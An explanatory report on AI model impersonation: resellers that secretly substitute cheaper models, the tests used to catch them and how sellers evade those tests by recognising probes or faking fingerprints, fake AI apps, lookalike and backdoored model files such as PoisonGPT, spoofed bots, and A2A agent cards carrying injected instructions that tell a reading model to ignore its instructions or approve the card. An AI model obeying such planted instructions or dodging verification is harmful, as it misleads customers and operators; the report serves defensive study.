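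Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave suspicious results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. In the worst case, a reseller answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while Anthropic's own service answered all of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, but they compared only three sellers. A low price is therefore a reason to suspect a reseller, though paying the official price or more does little to rule out substitution.

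Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Six resellers gave suspicious results in both rounds, three improved and two got worse. One of the two that got worse charged the official price for Astra and had passed the first round with 99% of its answers correct. In the second round it scored 25 points below OpenAI. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. This pattern would make sense if the reseller had started sending some requests to an older model.

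Three resellers also reported more than 4,400 input tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36. They may have added long hidden instructions to the request or invented the number. Wu and colleagues could check one of the three against their account balance, and that reseller had charged them for the extra tokens. Another reseller's count for Opus was typically about 59,500 tokens too high.

Four resellers returned requests to use a software tool, even though the researchers had forbidden tool use. The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers about code and software set-up. However, their prompts were short and harmless, with no passwords or long conversations, and resellers might treat prompts that include those differently.

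The sample excludes services that require payment in cryptocurrency or lack an English interface, so it leaves out much of the Chinese grey market, where substitution may be more or less common. Poor answers also do not prove substitution, because a reseller could make the real model's answers worse by adding clumsy instructions. In an early trial, the score for Opus rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

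### Names and benchmark scores

Customers often begin by asking the model its name. As with suspected copies, the answer is almost no evidence of which model is running, and here the seller can also instruct the model to give the advertised name. The model name in the response's data is no more reliable. One reseller that Wu and colleagues tested labelled 101 of 185 answers with a dated version of Astra's name and the rest with an undated one, although every request was for the same model.

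Benchmark scores are harder to fake, but a customer can still miss a substitution because a cheap model can match an expensive one on some tests. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that service H apparently substituted for it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%, a difference of about three questions. On AIME 2025, they scored 14.44% and 3.33%.

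Wu and colleagues selected their questions to avoid this problem, then simulated swaps by mixing answers from the official model with answers from cheaper ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 10% of Opus's answers, their test raised an alarm in 94% of simulations. But when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, replaced 25% of Astra's answers, the test raised an alarm in only 4% of simulations, rising to 78% when Luna replaced half. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions partly by looking at the same cheap models' answers.

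### Fingerprint probes

A fingerprint probe is a question chosen because models answer it differently, whether or not their answers are correct. LLMmap originally used eight such questions. To test it, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints whose underlying models they knew, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagging 3% of the honest cases and missing 5% of the swaps. But all the swaps in this test were complete, and the substitutes were models already found in the main audit.

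Later methods are cheaper or easier to interpret. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Language models are bad at choosing at random. One might pick 7 in 80% of its answers and another in 40%, so 50 repetitions are usually enough to tell them apart. An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests in total, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. They tested all 240 ways of completely replacing one of 16 models with another, and report high detection rates.

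The method calculates how likely it is that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and raises an alarm if that probability is below 5%. A customer who tested 20 honest resellers could therefore expect about one false alarm. For some models, even a small change to the hidden instructions or settings set off the alarm when the right model was still running.

*KBF* (2026) tests for swapped models using facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, which one model reliably gets right and another reliably gets wrong. It detected all 155 swaps that would have saved a seller money, and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest endpoints. But that sample is small, and a test that wrongly flagged one honest endpoint in ten would still have about a 19% chance of clearing all 16.

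A seller can also fine-tune a cheap, weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Wu and colleagues describe one such method, called GhostPrint. The seller needs to copy only the stronger model's answers to the probes, which is far easier than copying its abilities.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more general check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source, but does not identify the model behind an endpoint.

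The tester sends each prompt several times to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted copy of the promised model. A program then measures the difference between the two sets of answers with MMD, the statistic that providers can also use to detect unusual traffic. Two answers count as similar if they often have the same character in the same position. To estimate how large a difference chance could produce, the program repeatedly splits the combined answers at random into two groups and measures the difference between them. If the real difference is larger than 95% of these random ones, the endpoint fails.

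With ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints where companies hosted four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

The companies behind those 11 endpoints may not have cheated. A host may quantize a model, add default instructions or discourage repetition, and each of these changes the answers. In the paper *API-TAIL*, researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies allowed for such differences by raising the alarm threshold of Model Equality Testing until a wide range of honest configurations passed. With 200 requests, the test then never detected an endpoint that swapped 10% of its answers.

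Zhang and colleagues also ran the test, which found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. It found none for Gemini 2.5 Pro at service A on AIME, even though accuracy there was 40 points below Google's. In their experiment with known endpoints, the test missed 18.67% of the swaps.

### Looking for single strange answers

*API-TAIL*'s own method separates honest differences from swaps by treating each answer individually. An unusual temperature makes every answer from an endpoint a little more or less predictable, whereas a swap puts a few very strange answers among normal ones. The tester runs the promised model on its own computer and calculates how surprising that model finds each answer:

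$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the expected mean and variance of that surprise. If an answer has a total surprise of 60, the expected total is 40, and the standard deviation is 5, then $z$ is 4. The program first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which removes any shift that all the answers share. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations produce.

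The researchers tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models, and no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They also tested 16 combinations of the two models, various substitutes and two styles of request. With 200 requests and 10% of answers swapped, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. It failed completely in one, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running with its developer's default settings. Even 400 requests did not reveal a 10% swap in that case.

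An audit costs under $0.16 in requests and uses a few minutes of graphics processor time. But the tester needs the promised model's weights, so they can use the method to check a company that hosts an open model, but not a reseller of Claude or GPT.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities contain far more information than the text alone. If the official model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95.2% and the reseller's endpoint gives it 81%, a single request is enough to raise suspicion. But many endpoints return no probabilities, and a dishonest reseller can leave them out or make them up.

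Even when a service runs the model it advertises, the model's output probabilities vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the type of processor and with how many customers' requests it handles at once. A tester has to allow for this variation, and a quantized model may change the probabilities by little enough to fall within the same tolerance.

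### Small swaps and sellers who recognise a test

Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), analysed four ways a dishonest provider can escape detection: quantizing the model, substituting another model's answers at random, treating benchmark questions differently from other requests, and disclosing less information. A later version of the paper concludes that software-only checks are "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on text need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions, and tests on probabilities fail because of normal variation between runs.

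That verdict seems too harsh for crude fraud, since several cheap tests catch a seller who replaces every answer with a much weaker model. It is fair for sellers who swap only a little. Suppose a seller swaps a share $\rho$ of the answers and a tester recognises each swapped answer with probability $r$. The chance that $n$ independent probes all miss the fraud is

$$(1-\rho r)^n.$$

If the seller answers 10% of queries with a different model and the tester recognises half of those answers, each probe has a 5% chance of catching the seller. The chance that all sixty probes in a test fail to do so is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. If the seller swaps only 2% of answers, that chance rises to 55%.

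This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that genuine answers never look suspicious. If 1% of them do, sixty probes of a genuine endpoint will produce at least one suspicious answer 45% of the time, so a single suspicious answer doesn't justify an accusation. The tester has to count the suspicious answers and compare the total with the number expected from a genuine endpoint, which takes more probes.

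The larger problem is that the seller reads every request and can send anything that looks like a test to the real model. If it recognises a share $s$ of the probes, the chance of missing the fraud rises to

$$\big(1-\rho r(1-s)\big)^n.$$

A seller who recognises 90% of the probes in the first example has a 74% chance of passing all sixty. The tester would need about 600 probes to bring that chance back down to 4.6%. If the seller recognises every probe, the endpoint will pass however many the tester sends, while ordinary customers still get the cheap model.

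Many probes are easy to recognise because benchmarks and LLMmap's questions are public, and ordinary customers don't ask for a random colour 50 times. Some sellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, but these badges can at best describe the answers the verifier received.

A tester can make a test harder for the reseller to detect by using new questions, spacing them out and hiding them among ordinary requests. It is better still to test the answers to the customer's ordinary requests. *API-TAIL* can do this for open models because it needs only one answer to each prompt and no special questions. For a closed model, the customer could also send a random sample of real requests to the official service and compare the answers. This costs extra, and many people use a reseller because they cannot get official access.

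### Attestation

Cai and colleagues recommend a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or change. Attestation with such hardware works roughly like this:

1. The operator loads the software and the model's weights into the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a *hash* of them, a short code that changes completely if even one of the billions of parameters changes.
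3. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one for the promised model. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only the protected area can read it.

Checking the model's hash catches substitutions that text tests miss. A quantized model may write almost exactly like the original, but its hash is different. Recognising a test also doesn't help the seller, because the check doesn't depend on what the customer asks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that the protection slows the model only modestly.

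The customer still needs to know which hash to expect. Anyone can compute an open model's hash from its published weights, but for Claude or GPT the customer would have to rely on a hash that Anthropic or OpenAI published. The scheme also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because an operator who extracted it could sign false statements.

Attestation is also harder to rely on when customers buy through a reseller. Even if OpenAI's computers attested that they were running GPT-5, the reseller could pass on the attestation and answer from a cheaper model. To rule this out, OpenAI could sign each answer and tie the signature to the customer's exact request. Alternatively, the reseller could run its forwarding software in a protected area too, so that customers could check that it passes requests on unchanged. Neither arrangement proves that the bill is right unless a signature also covers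 the token count, and Wu and colleagues point out that even a signed count can be wrong.

All of this needs cooperation. A company that openly hosts Llama might offer attestation to win customers from less trustworthy competitors. A transfer station that relies on false accounts has no such incentive, and Anthropic has little reason to vouch for answers that people resell through accounts it is trying to close.

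## Fake AI apps, model files and agents

A reseller that swaps models still needs a model to answer its customers. Other impostors often just attach a well-known name to a website, a model file or a bot. Victims lose passwords, money or control over who uses their sites.

### Fake websites and installers

A Facebook advertisement for a "Luma Dream AI Machine" used the name of Luma AI, a real video generator. It led to a website with a "Start Free Now" button and a box for describing a video. Whatever visitors typed, the site showed a loading bar for a few seconds and then offered a file that was already on the server.

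*Text-to-Malware* (Ion, Joven and Gupta, 2025), written for Google's security company Mandiant, traces what happened next. The download contained a program with a video's icon and a name that seemed to end in .mp4. Opening it produced a false error message, which tempted the victim to try again. The second attempt installed the rest of the malware. The attackers could then record keystrokes and steal logins, card details and *cookies*, the small files that keep a browser logged in to a website. A thief with the right cookie may get into an account without the password.

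The campaign had used more than 30 websites and thousands of ads since mid-2024. In the European Union, a sample of over 120 ads reached more than 2.3 million users. Ion and colleagues stress that reach counts everyone whose account displayed the ad, not just victims.

Criminals were already using ChatGPT's name to spread malware in 2023. In about two months, Meta (2023) found around ten malware families posing as ChatGPT and similar tools, and blocked over 1,000 links to them. Some of the malware came as browser extensions that gave users working access to ChatGPT.

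In 2026 several campaigns targeted developers who wanted to install Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers often install such tools by copying a command from a web page into a terminal, a window for typing commands. *Fake Claude Code Install Pages Spread Infostealer Malware* (Underhill, 2026) describes pages that exploit this habit. According to IT-Online, the security company Kaspersky found a fake page that looked identical to the official instructions. It was advertised above the ordinary search results for "Claude Code download". Developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold passwords and access keys for their employers' systems.

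It is not enough to check who placed an ad or which address it leads to, although this is the usual advice. Graphika's *Malicious Commands* reports that fraudulent Google ads bought through verified advertiser accounts spiked in April. In May, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) described ads that linked to Anthropic's real website. Claude users can publish conversations as web pages there, and the attackers had published ones that led readers to run harmful commands.

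Attackers also react quickly to news. After Anthropic accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, attackers posted fake copies containing malware on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours. Trend Micro linked them to an operation that had impersonated more than 25 software brands since February.

Other fake apps contain no malware but overcharge their users. In 2023 the security company Sophos described an iPhone app called "Chat GBT" that charged $6 a week after a short trial, while OpenAI offered ChatGPT for free.

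### Store review, signed programs and takedowns

An app store can reject an app that uses another company's name without permission. But some of the malicious extensions Meta found were in official stores, and Meta thinks the criminals included working ChatGPT features to avoid suspicion there. Store review also doesn't protect a developer who installs a tool by pasting a command from a website.

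Windows and macOS can check whether a known developer has signed a program. In the Luma case, the attackers got around this check by including a genuine, signed program that loads other files from its own folder, and putting a malicious file in that folder. The program's signature was valid but didn't cover the malicious file.

Takedowns are often too slow. A trademark owner can challenge a lookalike web address through an international dispute procedure, but this usually takes about two months. The ad with the largest reach in Mandiant's sample reached about 301,000 accounts in five days. A fake site imitating the video generator Kling appeared in an ad one day after its address was registered. Reporting a site to its hosting company can be faster. However, in *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware*, Vincent and Rousseau (2026) tracked one campaign across 88 domains and at least ten hosting platforms,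 so removing one site would have left most of it running.

The advertising company is better placed to act because it can remove the ads that bring in victims. Mandiant says Meta had found and removed much of the Luma campaign before Mandiant contacted it. But after Meta blocked their ChatGPT links in 2023, some attackers switched to using the name of Google's Bard and smaller file-hosting services.

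Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has also let the agency sue anyone who poses as a business, and seek refunds for victims. The rule is more useful against a company that sells subscriptions under a false name than against an anonymous group abroad. Google believes the group behind the fake video generators has links to Vietnam.

Strict rules about names can also hurt honest developers. Someone who builds an app on Claude has a good reason to mention Claude in its description, and a store that removed every app that did so would punish developers for disclosing which model they use.

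### Lookalike packages and model files

Programmers download much of their software as *packages*, ready-made pieces of code fetched by name. Anyone can publish packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main collection for the Python language. On 29 January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was in the news, somebody uploaded packages called "deepseeek", with an extra "e", and "deepseekai".

Positive Technologies, a security company, found that both packages collected information about the user's computer, including settings where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. It alerted PyPI, which blocked normal downloads 29 minutes after the first package appeared and 8 minutes after the second. By then, people and programs had downloaded the packages 222 times. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because some downloads came from a tool that copies PyPI automatically and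 the packages stole data only after a user ran their command.

Hugging Face is a website where companies and individuals share AI models under account names. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports that attackers have registered account names there that resemble or match the names of known companies.

In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS offered a copy of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April to find and remove personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run an extra file. On Windows, that file installed a program that stole passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, searched for sensitive files and took screenshots.

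The fake became the top trending item on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated these numbers. All but ten of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The high numbers made the fake look legitimate, and a user who chose the most downloaded version would have been more likely to pick it. Hugging Face has removed the fake, but the download count doesn't show how many people it harmed.

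HiddenLayer found nearly identical malware in six other Hugging Face repositories, all from one account. One was advertised as a Qwen model distilled from the reasoning of Claude 4.6 Opus. Unofficial copies of Claude are popular enough that attackers use the promise of one as bait.

A fake model can also do harm without malware. In 2023, in a demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. The company uploaded the altered model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. A virus scanner would not flag such a file, because the false answer comes from ordinary model weights.

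### Deleted names with new owners

A developer can download the wrong model even after spelling its name correctly. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone else can register the name. It gives the example of a fictional company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. Clinics' software downloads the model as "DentalAI/toothfAIry". If DentalAI deletes its account, an attacker can register the name and upload a different model as "toothfAIry". The clinics' unchanged software will then download the attacker's version.

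After a simple deletion, the software stops working until the attacker acts, which gives the clinics a warning. There may be no such warning if another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the clinics notice nothing. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the clinics' software receives the attacker's model instead.

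The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original publishers had deleted their accounts. For each test, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing their own code. When they deployed the model, they gained access to the part of the cloud service that was running it.

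Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. This does not protect projects that download directly from Hugging Face.

Developers can protect themselves by *pinning* a model, which means specifying the exact version to download. Hugging Face gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents. An attacker who takes over the model's name cannot, in practice, create different files with the old identifier, so the pinned download fails. Developers can also keep a private copy, which still works if the original disappears.

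*Model signing* also covers later versions. The publisher calculates a hash of every file, as in hardware attestation, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Users check the signature with the publisher's public key. An attacker who registers DentalAI's old name would not have DentalAI's secret key.

| Situation | Does pinning help? | Does signing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker registers a deleted name | Yes | Yes, if the software requires the old publisher's signature |
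| Attacker breaks into the publisher's account and uploads a new version | Yes, until the user moves to that version | Yes, if the attacker did not also get the key |
| User picks a lookalike from the start | No, the user pins the fake | Only if the user checks for the real publisher's key |
| Downloaded file fetches more code when it runs | No | No, the signature doesn't cover the extra code |

The fake Privacy Filter belongs in the last two rows. Its loader fetched instructions from a public web page, so the attackers could change what it did without editing the files on Hugging Face.

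Pinning is little trouble for honest users, but it stops them from receiving corrections automatically. If the publisher fixes a dangerous error, somebody has to review the new version and change the pin.

### Bots that give a false name

When a program requests a web page, it normally includes a *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies it. OpenAI's program for fetching pages during a chat uses the name ChatGPT-User. Any other program can send the same name, so a scraper might use it on a website that blocks unknown bots but admits ChatGPT.

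DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of one of Meta's bots and 7.9 million that falsely used the name ChatGPT-User in early 2026. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it benefits if customers worry about impersonation. These numbers are small compared with the 7.9 billion AI agent requests it recorded in January and February.

On a small site, most of the traffic that appears to come from AI assistants can be fake. Duane Forrester checked two weeks of visits to his new website for *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake*, an article in Search Engine Journal. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the network addresses their bots use, and Forrester compared each visitor's address with those listed for the bot name it gave.

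| Name given | Requests | Not from a listed address |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants fetching a page for a user | 33 | 27 |
| Googlebot | 799 | 692 |
| Perplexity's crawler | 36 | 24 |
| CCBot, from the web archive Common Crawl | 20 | 20 |

Some of the false assistants requested files where websites keep passwords, which a real assistant would have no reason to do. The difference from DataDome's figures makes sense if criminals scan almost every website, however obscure, while real assistants mostly visit sites that people ask about.

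An unlisted address does not prove that a bot is fake. Forrester notes that Perplexity has used addresses outside its published list. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) studied another website for four weeks and found that the site's network provider had verified none of the requests made under the name Perplexity-User. It is better to investigate further, as Forrester did with CCBot by looking up who owned each address.

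A listed IP address is better evidence, but many companies rent their servers from cloud providers and share address ranges with other customers. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive, which puts small operators at a disadvantage.

Using a famous name can also get a bot turned away. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that sites refused 18% to 28% of requests sent from a campus network under AI bots' names, depending on the name. They refused 5.7% of requests from an unknown research bot and 0.2% of control requests that looked like the Chrome browser. Some sites may have refused the AI bots' names because they correctly noticed that requests from a campus could not have come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

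These refusals give bots a reason to pose as ordinary browsers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) placed unique markers on web pages and looked for them in chatbots' answers. The chatbot Solar's answers contained markers from pages served to visitors that identified themselves as Chrome, Safari, Firefox or Edge. Checking for the names of declared bots therefore misses bots that identify themselves as browsers.

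### How a bot signs its requests

A bot can prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, whatever network it uses. *HTTP Message Signatures* is a general standard for signing web requests, and *Web Bot Auth* adapts it for bots. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The bot's operator creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed location on its own website.
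2. Before sending a request, the bot writes a short message $m$ with the name of the website it is visiting, the address that leads to its public key, the time of signing and an expiry time. It signs $m$ with the private key and attaches the signature $s$ to the request.
3. The website uses the address in the request to fetch the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The website rebuilds $m$ from the request and checks the signature.

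In symbols,

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private}}(m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{\text{public}}(m,s)=\text{valid or invalid}.$$

The website can check a signature with the public key but cannot make one. With a message authentication code, every website would need the bot's secret key, and any of them could then impersonate the bot.

Suppose a scraper visits a bookshop's website and claims to be ChatGPT's agent. The scraper can copy the agent's name and give the address of OpenAI's public key. But it does not have OpenAI's private key, so its signature fails the check.

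The bookshop must also record which address each key came from. Otherwise the scraper could visit under its own name, so that the bookshop saves the scraper's public key. It could then sign a second request with its own private key while giving OpenAI's address. The bookshop would find a matching key and accept the request as OpenAI's, and OpenAI could not notice or prevent this.

A thief who captures a signed request may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the website's name, the thief can attach it to a request for any page on that site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. In an example OpenAI request published by the security company Castle, the signature expires after one hour and the request includes a *nonce*, a value meant to be used only once. A website that records the nonces it receives can refuse a request that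 repeats one. Operators can also sign the exact page address, but the signature may then fail if an intermediate server rearranges the address.

Stolen private keys are a bigger problem. The operator can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites may keep using their saved copies until those expire. The draft has no faster way to cancel a key.

Companies started using signed requests before the standard was finished. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its agents' requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check such signatures. Website owners who use one of those three providers may not need to build the check themselves. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, its guide for bot operators, explains how to create a key and register a bot.

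### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at a certain address signed the message, not that the bot is honest or has the website owner's permission to visit. A criminal can register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If the domain resembles OpenAI's, people may mistake the bot for one of OpenAI's, as with other lookalike names.

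Website owners therefore need to know which addresses to trust. PPC Land describes registries, which are lists of bots' key addresses that a website can import. These save each owner from researching every bot, but they give influence to whoever maintains the popular lists. Websites might block a small search engine that signs all its requests because no large registry includes it.

The signature also doesn't show who is using an agent or why. If a customer tells ChatGPT's agent to copy a competitor's prices, the request carries a genuine OpenAI signature. This is good for the customer's privacy, and the draft advises against keys tied to individual people. But the website then has to decide how much copying to allow from OpenAI's agents as a whole.

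Meunier and Major also warn that a site can't infer anything about a request's sender from a missing signature. Most web requests, including those from ordinary browsers, are unsigned, so a site that blocked all unsigned requests would turn away nearly every human visitor.

### False agent cards

Agents also have to identify themselves to one another. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that lets one company's agent give work to another's. Each agent has an *agent card*, a file that lists its name, skills and address for requests. The agent assigning a task, called the orchestrator, reads the cards and picks a helper, often without human review.

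Suppose a travel company's orchestrator needs an agent to book a hotel. An attacker publishes an agent card with a well-known booking service's name but the attacker's own address. The orchestrator picks the fake agent and sends it the guest's name, dates and payment card number. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) traces this risk to the lack of mandatory signing, which lets attackers forge skills, insert false addresses or pose as trusted agents.

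A2A lets the booking service sign its card with a private key, and an orchestrator that has the matching public key can then check whether anyone has changed the address. However, an attacker can publish a fake card without a signature, and an orchestrator that accepts unsigned cards may never detect it. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) recommends both a trusted registry of agents and signatures backed by a trusted authority.

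A publisher can correctly sign a card that makes false claims about its own agent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten kinds of manipulation. Some cards exaggerate an agent's accuracy or advertise skills it doesn't have. Others contain instructions, such as telling the language model that reads the card to ignore its earlier instructions, or telling an automated checker to approve the card. Attackers can also hide instructions in long, harmless text.

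The researchers tried to detect these tricks with format checks, searches for suspicious wording and a language model that judges the card's meaning. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the best judge caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, depending on which of nine models was the judge. The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, and criminals who could test their cards against the checker first would probably evade it more often.

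An honest company could lose business because of a false alarm without knowing it, since the orchestrator would choose another agent. A checker with a 1.7% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 170 of every 10,000 honest cards. For now there are very few cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310.

Companies can also limit the damage from a bad choice. The travel company's orchestrator could send an unfamiliar booking agent only the dates and the city, and withhold the guest's card number until a person approves the agent.
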